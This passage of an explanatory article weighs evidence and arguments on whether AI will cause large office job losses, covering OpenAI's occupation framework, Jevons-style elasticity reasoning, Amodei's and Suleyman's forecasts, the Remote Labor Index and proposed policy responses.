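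Companies have good reasons to move slowly. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that an employer has to redesign its processes, connect AI to existing systems, manage errors and legal risks, and work out whether automation is cheaper than paying people. Companies that use AI may not use it to replace anyone. The writer Cal Newport interviewed several small-business owners who used AI heavily and found that they mostly used it to write rough software tools that simplified parts of their work. He compared these tools with the programs he wrote in a summer job as a teenager, which did not put any of the firm's consultants out of work.

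Job losses may also be missing because companies tried AI and found it too expensive or not productive enough. In spring 2026 there were signs that cost was a problem. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools within months, according to the news aggregator Particle News. One Microsoft division began cancelling most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and told engineers to move to GitHub Copilot by the end of June. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was about to start charging Copilot customers by usage.

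These cases show that AI was expensive, but not that it was useless. Uber's engineers almost certainly used the tools heavily, since the company spent its budget so fast. Microsoft moved its engineers from a rival's AI tool to its own rather than back to writing code by hand. Cost can still protect jobs, because an employer has no financial reason to replace a worker with an AI agent that costs as much. But that protection lasts only until the agent becomes cheaper or gets more done for the same money.

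Altman told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were "also the ones hiring the most". If slow adoption explains the missing losses, those companies should have been the first to cut jobs. A study of almost 22,000 American businesses by the financial technology company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs gives his claim some support. Headcount grew by 10.2 per cent at businesses spending more than $30 per employee per month on AI, according to 华尔街见闻.

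However, growing companies have more money to spend on AI, so the growth may have come first. Also, $30 a month per employee buys little more than a chatbot subscription. Many of these "heavy" adopters may have barely started to change how they work. If so, their hiring is weak evidence of what full adoption would do.

Altman still thought adoption was slow in October 2026, when he told Stanford's business school that AI would take over tasks more slowly than many people expected. ChatGPT had about a billion users by August, so personal use was no longer at an early stage and the delay was mostly inside companies. It is less clear that cost was still holding them back by the end of the year. The spring examples concern coding tools at two large companies, and a company that overspends its budget one year can set a bigger one for the next.

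### OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework

In April 2026, a month before Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI released a framework that tried to bring these considerations together. It sorts 921 American occupations, covering about 148 million jobs, by how AI might affect them in the near term. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) describes the method, which uses three yes-or-no questions and a comparison with data on how people use ChatGPT.

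The first question is whether AI can be used extensively in the occupation. Richmond measures this exposure using earlier researchers' ratings of which tasks language models could affect, weighting each task by the time it takes. Jobs with low exposure, such as electrician and roofer, go into a group with "less immediate change".

The remaining jobs are classified by whether AI is likely to reduce the number of workers needed. This depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If cheaper services attract enough extra customers, AI is not likely to reduce the number of workers, and the job belongs to the group that could "grow with AI". OpenAI gives tutors and personal financial advisers as examples.

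If AI is likely to reduce the number of workers needed, the last question is whether the work could be done with much less human involvement. Richmond counts a person as necessary if the law or accountability requires one, if the service depends on trust or personal contact, or if the work is physical. For example, AI might produce a court transcript, but most American jurisdictions require a human court reporter to certify it. Jobs that still need a person "will reorganize", and OpenAI includes lawyers and accountants in this group. The rest, including data-entry clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders, are at "high automation risk".

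Richmond then compared the four groups with work-related conversations on consumer versions of ChatGPT in the second half of 2025 and with official unemployment figures.

| Group | Share of jobs | Working time AI could affect | Working time reflected in ChatGPT use | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
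| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

The usage figures support Altman's point about slow adoption. Even in the jobs at highest risk, people were using ChatGPT for only about a quarter of the work it could affect. Citing the study, Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported that wider use of AI would not necessarily make these workers the first to lose their jobs. Unemployment had risen most in the group least exposed to AI. OpenAI warned that this did not prove AI had no effect, since the first signs might appear in hiring, pay or entry-level openings.

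OpenAI's framework is less reassuring than Altman was in Sydney. Richmond says employment may decline in the jobs that reorganise, even though they will still need people. Together with the jobs at high risk, they make up 42 per cent of the total, or about 62 million jobs, while the group that could grow has about 18 million. Richmond stresses that these figures are not forecasts of job losses, and all 62 million jobs could survive.

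It also leaves out much of what Altman relied on in Sydney. The main results treat personal contact as necessary in work such as teaching and live care, but they don't include customers' general preference for talking to a person. Richmond says AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of an online customer service representative, but that many people would still rather speak to a human. The framework doesn't account for that preference when sorting customer service jobs, so it exaggerates the risk to them if Altman is right about how much people care.

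Some of the framework's weaknesses come from using AI to judge its own effects. Richmond asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 which occupations need a person and how demand for their services would respond to lower prices, and describes the answers about demand as rough approximations. GPT-5.4 estimated the elasticity for teachers at 0.3 to 0.45 (ignoring the minus sign), while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found 0.72. Software developers are also hard to classify. OpenAI lists them among the jobs that will reorganise, but according to Richmond, demand for their work is among the most responsive to price, which would suggest growth.

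The usage data are also incomplete, because they cover consumer accounts but not the systems that companies buy for their staff. Richmond did not know each user's job and assigned conversations to occupations by task, so a salesperson's request for ChatGPT to write a program would count as AI use by a programmer. In separate research, OpenAI found that 43.5 per cent of work messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned tasks outside the user's own occupation.

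The framework may also overstate the danger, because it treats tasks as more separate than they are. When AI takes over part of a job, the worker has more time for the parts AI can't do, and those may become more valuable. In the longer run, AI could make some services so abundant that demand can't keep up. Richmond also expects that the need for human workers will change as robots improve and customers' preferences shift. If people come to care less about dealing with a person, as Smith suspects they will, jobs that depend on personal contact would be less protected.

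## The case that cheaper work creates more work

In OpenAI's framework, some occupations could "grow with AI" because lower prices might attract enough new customers to keep their workers busy. Several business leaders and economists apply that reasoning to office work in general, and most of them had already expected no collapse in jobs.

### Those who expected no collapse

David Solomon, the chief executive of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, argues from history. "I'm not in the job apocalypse camp," he said on the bank's podcast in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. He later wrote in the New York Times that American civilian employment had grown by 145 per cent since 1962, according to Rogelberg. That is about 1.4 per cent a year, and much of it reflects a larger population and the entry of women into paid work. Far more people have jobs after six decades of computers and automation,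 although the figure can't show that technology created those jobs.

Economists at Solomon's bank nonetheless expect, as their baseline, that AI will displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs over the whole period of adoption, according to *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*, an article in Faster, Please!. Joseph Briggs, one of those economists, later put the figure at about 9 per cent of the American workforce, or 15 million people, over ten years. Solomon argues that the economy will create other jobs for displaced workers.

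Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of the chips that most AI models run on, argues that automating a job's tasks leaves its purpose intact. At Davos in January 2026, he joked that anyone watching him and his interviewer at work would take them for typists, according to Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. Software that did their typing would not end their jobs. He applied the same reasoning to nurses, who he said spend nearly half their time on paperwork. If AI does the paperwork, he argued, hospitals can treat more patients and will hire more nurses.

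A purpose can survive while fewer people serve it, so Huang also needs a reason for employers to expand. He gave one at an event for start-up founders in July, saying that hospitals have a backlog of patients and companies have a "backlog of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*). 凤凰网 pointed out that the jobs will still disappear if customers want no more than they already buy, or if the owner keeps the savings as profit.

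Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, gives the most detailed account of where the extra work would come from. In a December 2025 essay quoted in Willison (2025), he predicted that most AI use would go to things nobody does today, such as reviewing contracts that companies now sign without reading. He told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that engineers have clustered in technology companies because software projects cost too much to justify elsewhere. If AI agents make an engineer two to ten times more productive, a marketing or accounting department can afford its own software, which someone then has to maintain. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Tech is in turmoil*, Levie argues that more code makes systems more complicated, which leads to more problems with upgrades, failures and security. He accepts that AI is displacing people at technology companies.

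Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls the general pattern the "Jevons employment effect". In a note for Apollo (2026), he predicted that cheaper legal, accounting and consulting work would expand the market so much that more people would work in those fields. His chart of this effect is an illustration and contains no data.

### When the argument holds

The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who wrote about coal in 1865. James Watt's steam engine had produced more than twice as much power from the same amount of coal, yet Britain's use of coal tripled, according to Klein in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*. Cheaper power had made coal worth using for many more purposes. Slok and Levie treat labour as the resource.

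Whether the paradox occurs depends on demand elasticity, or how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Suppose labour is the only cost of a service, AI is free and the price is always proportional to the cost. If AI cuts the labour needed for each unit to 1/k of its old level, the price also falls to 1/k of its old level. If the elasticity is e at every price, customers buy k^e times as much. Employment is labour per unit times the number of units, so it is multiplied by (1/k) × k^e, or k^(e−1).

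| Demand elasticity (e) | Employment if labour per unit halves (k = 2) | Employment if labour per unit falls to a tenth (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 of the old level | 0.32 |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times the old level | 3.16 times |

Employment grows only if the elasticity is above 1. Klein's figures for coal imply an elasticity of about 2.6 if Watt's engine was the only reason for the increase, but Britain was industrialising anyway, so the true figure was probably lower. Demand for food is inelastic, which is why farming's share of American workers shrank so much as farms became more productive. A larger k makes the gain or loss in jobs larger, so powerful AI is better than weak AI for employment in an occupation with elastic demand, and much worse in one with inelastic demand.

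Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had forecast the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, made this argument on 5 May 2026, three weeks before Altman spoke in Sydney. He said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people do the other 10 per cent, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that Amodei also cited Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If one hour of a ten-hour job still needs a person, that person can't finish the job more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is.

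In Amodei's example, k = 10. Ten people who are each ten times as productive can all keep their jobs only if customers buy ten times as much, which requires an elasticity of 1 if the price falls to a tenth. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy a little over three times as much, and about three of the ten people keep their jobs. Those three spend all their time on the part that AI can't do, as Amodei said. But his remark only describes how people who still have the job spend their time, so it would be equally true whether employment tripled or fell by two-thirds.

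He seemed aware of this. He said companies could do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". He also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unusual ways. The formula compares employment before and after customers have adjusted, but leaves out the period in between. A law firm can dismiss staff long before cheaper contracts bring in new clients.

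The other assumptions mostly favour the optimistic case. Few services have labour as their only cost. If wages are half the cost and AI halves the labour, the price falls by only a quarter, and demand then needs an elasticity of about 2.4 to keep employment level. The price falls by less once the company pays for the AI, and may not fall at all if the company faces little competition. Elasticity can also decline as the price falls. A business that reviews every contract it signs has little use for more reviews, even free ones. The formula also counts total hours of labour, regardless of who works them. The tenth of a lawyer's work that remains may be the part that clients want from a partner, so more demand for it may not create work for trainees.

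One omission works the other way, because customers can spend what they save elsewhere. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the labour cuts both employment in the occupation and customers' spending on the service by 29 per cent. If customers spend the savings on things made by other people at similar wages, that spending supports as many jobs as the occupation lost. Total employment can therefore stay the same even where the Jevons paradox does not hold, although the people who lost their jobs may not get the new ones. Likewise, a boom in one occupation may draw spending away from others, so the number of radiologists or programmers is poor evidence for or against a jobs apocalypse.

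### Displacement and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a fuller account of these effects. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs, and the savings raise demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect).

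The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money automation saves. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year and software can do the same work for $48,000, the clerk loses the job and the economy gains only $2,000 to spend elsewhere. If the software costs $5,000, the economy gains $45,000. Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation, because it displaces as many people but creates much less new demand.

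In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argued that the creation of new tasks that need people offsets automation more powerfully than the other effects that counter it. These tasks bring labour back into production, as when companies that had computerised their records began to need database administrators. They also warned that workers may lack the skills new technologies require, and that businesses may automate too much.

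Rogelberg cited this work in support of Solomon, writing that Acemoglu had found AI's displacement effect to be "typically offset" by demand for labour that comes from higher productivity. That overstates the 2018 paper, which sets out a theoretical framework and does not measure whether the forces it identifies cancel out for AI. The paper also puts more weight on new tasks than on productivity.

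The same economists reached less comforting conclusions when they used data from American industries to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. In a 2019 article for the Journal of Economic Perspectives, Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that displacement had accelerated, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. Solomon's record since 1962 therefore includes a recent period in which the balance between displacement and new tasks shifted against workers. According to the article, automation also always reduces labour's share of the value an industry produces, so workers can keep their jobs and still receive a smaller share of that value.

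### Radiologists, call centres and software engineers

Huang and Slok both cite radiologists as proof. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. He later conceded he had spoken too broadly. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in a radiology journal which found that the number of practising radiologists in America grew by about 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022.

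Hinton was clearly wrong about the jobs, but it is much less clear that AI created any. Half of that twelve-year period came before his prediction, and the American population grew by about 8 per cent over the whole period, so most of the increase only kept pace with the number of potential patients. Huang has put the growth at about 20 per cent over the past few years, which is hard to confirm from official counts. The government's survey found 29,250 radiologists in May 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist among the 6 highest-paying jobs in America*, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 31,960 for May 2023. The 9 per cent difference could be due to chance, because the later figure has a standard error of 5.2 per cent. The survey also omits the self-employed, who include many doctors.

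Slok (2026), *The Radiologist Paradox*, notes that radiologists earn more than $500,000 a year, and Slok (2026), *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer*, adds that the cost of a scan has fallen by 70 per cent while the number of scans has risen. But most of what a scan costs may be the machine and the people who run it. If those became cheaper while a doctor still had to read every image, hospitals would need more radiologists because there would be more images to read. That would not show what happens when software does the reading. The high pay suggests a shortage, and since the number of training places limits how many doctors can enter the field, employment would have changed slowly whatever AI did to demand.

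Slok's evidence on call centres comes from the Philippines, where employment in the industry nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, according to industry association figures reported by Fortune. Most of that period came before ChatGPT. The Philippines also handles calls for companies in richer countries, so some of its new jobs may be ones that Americans or Australians used to have. Separating growth from relocation would require counting jobs in those countries too. By contrast, the software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer service roles in 2025, and its chief executive explained that he needed "less heads".

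The evidence on software engineers is more recent but no more conclusive. Huang has said, without a checkable source, that their numbers rose by about 10 per cent in a year. Levie had shared a social media post citing data from the jobs site TrueUp, which put advertised engineering posts at a three-year high. That data doesn't measure how many engineers are employed, and a three-year window leaves out the hiring boom of 2021 and early 2022. O'Reilly concluded from the research in spring 2026 that AI was affecting entry-level software work, that official figures differed for "software developers" and "computer programmers", and that the net effect on the profession was still unknown.

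Spreadsheets are another common example. Klein, a New York Times columnist, writes that people predicted mass unemployment for bookkeepers after the first electronic spreadsheet appeared in 1979, and that the number of accountants then quadrupled over forty years. Bookkeepers and accountants do different jobs, though, so the number of accountants could have risen while the number of bookkeepers fell. Job losses can also be delayed. Lichtenberg notes that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers at first, but that the number of tellers fell sharply over two decades.

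### If AI can do the new tasks too

In all these examples, machines did some tasks and left others to people, but AI companies are trying to build something that can do every task. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", as Fortune (2026) reported. Klein doubts that mass unemployment is coming, but he accepts that AI's flexibility might let it replace workers where earlier tools assisted them. New tasks create jobs only if people do them, so if an AI model can learn a new task as soon as someone thinks of it, the force that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider most powerful disappears.

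The elasticity formula shows how abruptly this could happen. In an occupation with an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises to 3.2 times its old level when AI does 90 per cent of the work. At 99 per cent, k is 100 and employment is ten times its old level. At 100 per cent, there is no human part left to expand, and employment is zero. No real occupation would follow the formula exactly, but the example explains why a boom in hiring is weak evidence that jobs are safe from much better AI. Noah Smith, writing in Noahpinion, noted the common intuition that Levie's argument "works until it doesn't", though he thought it was probably right for now.

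Horses followed a similar path, and the economist Wassily Leontief asked in 1983 whether the same could happen to people. Demand for horses grew alongside steam power for generations, because goods still had to get to and from the station, then collapsed once tractors and lorries could do the remaining work. Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, dates the peak of America's horse population to about 1920, when railways were some ninety years old.

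Economists reply that, because of comparative advantage, even someone who is worse at everything is worth employing for the tasks at which they are least bad. Suppose that in an hour a server running AI can produce either 100 data analyses or 10 client letters, while a person can produce one analysis or two letters. The server is faster at both, but it gives up 10 analyses for every letter it writes, while a person gives up only half an analysis. A company that needs 10 letters does better to have a person write them in five hours and use the server for analyses.

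The reply depends on AI capacity being scarce. With unlimited servers, the company would give up nothing by using one for letters. Even if capacity is scarce, the work left for people may not pay enough to live on. In the example, five hours of human labour replace one hour of server time, so if the server costs $100 an hour, the company will pay people at most $20 an hour. If the server's price falls to $10 an hour, the company will pay them at most $2.

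Smith sees a further limit because data centres compete with people for land, food and energy. As data centres multiply, the value of people's comparative advantage keeps falling. In the worst case, wages would drop while the cost of living rose. This happened to horses, which could still pull carts in 1930 but whose work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Jobs that customers want a person to do would be protected, since a server can't replace the person, but those jobs would then have to employ nearly everyone who needs a wage.

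## The case that large job losses are still coming

Most people who expect AI to destroy large numbers of jobs agree with Altman that it had destroyed few by mid-2026. But they think this was because employers were not yet making full use of what AI could do, and that the losses will come when they do.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast of this kind in an interview published on 28 May 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The reporters paraphrased the figures, so his exact words are unknown.

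Reports that leave out "entry-level" turn this into a forecast about half of all office jobs. That is a far larger claim, and closer to the one Ford's Jim Farley made. Axios encouraged the confusion with its headline about "a white-collar bloodbath", and its reporters added, in their own words, that AI could wipe out tens of millions of jobs very quickly.

Losing half of entry-level office jobs might not raise unemployment as far as Amodei forecasts. American unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026. Even if nobody who lost one of these jobs found other work, the jobs would have to make up about 12 per cent of the labour force for unemployment to reach 10 per cent, and nearly a third for it to reach 20 per cent. The top of Amodei's range therefore implies heavy losses among other workers too.

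Amodei told Axios that cancer might be cured and the economy might grow by 10 per cent a year while "20% of people don't have jobs", so he was not predicting a slump. When Altman said in Sydney that he was delighted to be wrong, the earliest date in Amodei's range for the job losses was still two days away and the latest was four years away.

Amodei repeated the figure for entry-level jobs in January 2026, but his main statements in May and June gave no numbers.

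| Date | What Amodei predicted | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent | May 2030 |
| January 2026 | AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" in one to five years | January 2031, if the five years start again |
| May 2026 | People do the tenth of a job that AI leaves, though fast change may strain the economy | None |
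| June 2026 | "A decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" | None |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the January wording from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" is vaguer than "eliminate", because AI can disrupt a job without ending it. Elsewhere in the essay Amodei used "displace", and he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

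Journalists disagreed about whether Amodei had softened his warnings. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* counted him among the executives who had, because of what he said in May. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, thought he had escalated again in June. Both readings have some support. His phrase "a decent possibility" sounds less confident than his January statement that he would "bet pretty strongly" against the labour market adapting to AI as it had to earlier machines. But in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also warned that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", which no amount of good management could remove.

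Amodei has qualified his forecast but not withdrawn it. In a footnote to the June essay, he refers readers to the January essay for the full argument. His company is more careful about numbers. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts that AI may unavoidably displace some workers, "though we cannot say how much".

### Olah's and Suleyman's warnings

Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah raised the "real possibility" of very large job displacement on 25 May 2026, the day before Altman's appearance in Sydney. Speaking at the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, he said that supporting the people affected would be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". The full text, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), gives no number or date for the displacement.

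Olah was most worried about poor countries. A few rich countries develop nearly all advanced AI, and he said no mechanism exists for sharing the gains globally. If AI took over the work of call centres in Manila, for example, much of the profit might go to companies that pay taxes in California.

Olah's and Altman's statements are compatible, although Axios presented the two men as members of "warring camps". Olah described a possibility, and Altman said a day later that the risk might still materialise. They seem to differ on how likely it is, but neither gave a probability.

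Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a bolder forecast in February 2026, telling the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He said AI would fully automate most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff "within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That puts his deadline between February and August 2027.

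Fortune (2026) took this to mean that graduates of law and business schools would be "out of luck" in 18 months. But Suleyman's claim was about tasks, which makes it weaker than a claim about jobs. It is also unclear whether he meant that AI would be able to do the tasks by then or that companies would be using it to do them.

### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

Amodei thinks AI will break the usual pattern of automation because it can do so many kinds of mental work at once. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes that pattern in farming, where machines first made farmers more productive, then took over nearly all the work, and people moved to factories and later to offices.

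Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities. If AI took over only junior legal work, a law graduate could try consulting. If it takes over junior work in all three fields, the graduate has to look for a very different kind of work and compete with everyone else who has lost the same options.

Amodei also argues that AI is overtaking people in order of ability, starting with the least able. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at programming, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. Retraining would do little for the people overtaken first, because AI would soon be better than them in their new occupation too. He fears they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". This is the weakest part of his case, because AI's abilities are uneven and the people it displaces first may not be the least able.

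Altman cited that same unevenness to explain why so few jobs had been lost. Amodei replies that AI companies fix most such weaknesses, often within months. They record what each model does badly, collect examples and train the next model on them. Early image generators, for example, often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. Many people thought this weakness was permanent, but developers fixed it.

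Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is less sure. In an essay that Lichtenberg reported on in July 2026, he called AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and pointed out that the Labor Department's database contains no occupation in which people use Claude for every task. But an employer can cut jobs long before AI does every task in them, as in the earlier example of the ten loan processors.

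Amodei also responds to Altman's point about the "human part" of work, though he says he is less certain of this response. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people caring for her. Amodei accepts that a human touch matters in some jobs, but he doubts there are enough of them to provide work "for nearly everyone in the labor market".

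He says that fast change makes the transition more painful but does not by itself stop employment from recovering. His case for permanent losses therefore depends on AI being able to do both the old jobs and the new ones.

### Why the losses could come late

Amodei expects AI that can do most or all jobs to arrive well before the end of his five-year range. He allowed the extra time because some companies will take years to adopt it, and he thinks this delay will "merely buy us time". Altman observed the same slow adoption in Sydney.

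Even a company that has adopted AI may not cut jobs for some time. In 2025, Axios described a typical sequence in which managers stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later replace the remaining staff with AI. The reporters expected this change to be gradual at first and then sudden.

A recession could then bring many of the losses at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 office staff and AI could do a fifth of their work. Business is good and reorganising is disruptive, so the company keeps everyone. Then sales fall by 10 per cent. Without AI the company would need 900 people, but with AI it needs only 720, so it cuts 280 jobs instead of 100. When sales recover, it needs only 800 people, so the 200 jobs that AI made unnecessary years earlier are permanently lost.

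This is plausible, but an employer under no pressure might instead use the spare fifth of its staff's time to develop new products. By the time the recession came, those products might be earning enough to pay for the staff.

Amodei describes another route to job losses, in which established companies never reorganise and start-ups take their customers. If a start-up with 20 employees and a lot of AI takes all the business of a company with 200, the market loses 180 jobs. A survey would still show that the heavy user of AI was hiring and the company that ignored it was shrinking. Altman's observation that the biggest adopters were "also the ones hiring the most" is therefore what one would expect whether he or Amodei is right.

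### The Remote Labor Index

The argument depends on AI becoming able to do whole pieces of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 freelance projects, most of them from professionals on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. They took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with means of 28.9 hours and $633.

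Each AI agent received the project's written brief and the necessary files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5 per cent of the total, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many agents handed in corrupted or unfinished files, and some produced eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes.

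By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to 凤凰网. The improvement came partly from adding a second AI agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and from letting Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, which is about 99 projects in a set of 240. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

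An increase from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months is strong evidence for Amodei's claim that gaps in AI's abilities close quickly. It also means the low scores of 2025 are no longer much reassurance about jobs.

The cost of this performance is less clear. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project in July, each success would have cost about $930, more than the average professional charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would be about $363 per success, still more than the median price of $200. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reported that the model did well only at its high-effort setting, where it was very expensive.

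A score of 41.3 per cent does not mean that AI could replace 41.3 per cent of workers. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, although these activities take up much of an ordinary office job. They also included all the information needed in every brief, whereas a junior analyst often has to find out what the manager wants, notice that a figure is missing and ask a colleague for it.

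AI models performed less impressively on tasks from an actual workplace. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

In other ways the index may understate the threat to office workers. It includes a lot of design, animation and audio work, whereas AI is generally better at writing, research and programming. Checking AI's work may also be quick. Evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average to judge each piece, though they had a professional's version beside them. If clients could check as quickly, they could try AI first on every project and hire a person only when it failed. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, freelancers would lose about two-fifths of these projects, unless lower prices brought in new ones.

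The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reduces the debate about AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will reliably do many work tasks, and how many new jobs the economy will create and how quickly. The Remote Labor Index helps answer the first question but does little to answer the second.

### What would refute the forecast

The argument allows for a delay, so a calm labour market in 2026 does not refute it, and neither would a calm one in 2027. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". For both him and Amodei to be right, unemployment would have to rise to at least 10 per cent between mid-2027 and May 2030. That is possible, since American unemployment rose from 5 to 10 per cent in under two years during the financial crisis.

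May 2030 is the fairest deadline for Amodei's original forecast. If entry-level office jobs have not fallen by close to half by then, he will have been wrong about the scale or the speed. He said only that AI "could" eliminate them, but using that word to excuse any outcome would make the forecast useless to anyone planning a career. So would restarting the five years each time he repeats it.

Amodei's reasoning can be tested before 2030. Suppose that by 2028 AI can reliably do most junior office work and most large companies have reorganised around it, yet they employ as many juniors as before. The delay would then have ended without the predicted job losses, which would seriously weaken his argument. If AI is still failing at ordinary office work in 2028, his timetable was wrong, but the rest of his argument could still be right.

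Suleyman's forecast has the earliest deadline, August 2027. Companies already look unlikely to have automated as much work as he predicted by then, because ChatGPT use in late 2025 covered little of the work AI could affect. His forecast is more plausible if it is read as a claim about what AI can do, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November 2026.

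The American unemployment rate reached 10 per cent in 2009 and almost 15 per cent in 2020, and AI caused neither rise, so high unemployment would not prove Amodei right. Better evidence would be a recession after which entry-level office jobs failed to return while other jobs recovered. Anthropic's framework also recommends watching pay and the share of national income that goes to workers, because jobs can get worse without disappearing.

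### OpenAI's own proposals

In 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed taxes on automated labour, a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour working week. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the idea that workers have little to fear from AI.

The public wealth fund is the easiest to reconcile with Altman's forecast. Such a fund holds investments on behalf of citizens, who share in the returns. It would be useful even if everyone kept their job, because AI could still shift income from workers to company owners. Altman has wanted something similar since at least 2021.

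Taxes on automated labour make most sense if a lot of human labour disappears. Governments generally tax wages more heavily than profits, so a company that replaces a clerk with software usually reduces tax revenue. Governments would need a new tax to replace that revenue only if this happened often. In 2025 Amodei suggested a related measure, a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models.

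The shorter week is a way to avoid layoffs. If AI makes ten people 25 per cent more productive, their employer can get the same output from eight of them working 40 hours a week or from all ten working 32. Altman predicted in July that AI would not shorten the working week. He could still support the trials without contradicting himself, since a government has more reason to promote shorter hours if employers won't introduce them on their own.

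The paper fits what Altman said in Sydney, where he left the risk open, much better than it fits the headlines that AI won't cause a jobs apocalypse. The Carnegie Endowment places him among "the alarmed", alongside Amodei and Suleyman. But the paper does not show that he disbelieves his own forecast, because people can prepare for outcomes they don't expect.

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on policy than their chief executives' forecasts suggest. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced an initial $200 million in June for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic's framework sets out measures for unemployment of about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent and above any previous peak. At 5 per cent, it would give Americans investment accounts partly funded with shares in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would extend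 unemployment benefits and support regulation to slow how quickly companies replace people. Anthropic wants these rules to apply to every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors.

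## The argument that the message changed for commercial and political reasons

Altman said he had become less worried about jobs because the losses he expected had not happened. Many reporters and commentators suspected other reasons. OpenAI was preparing to go public, polls showed that Americans disliked AI, and politicians were discussing tighter control of the industry. Any of these could lead a chief executive to sound more reassuring without changing his mind.

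### Fortune's headline

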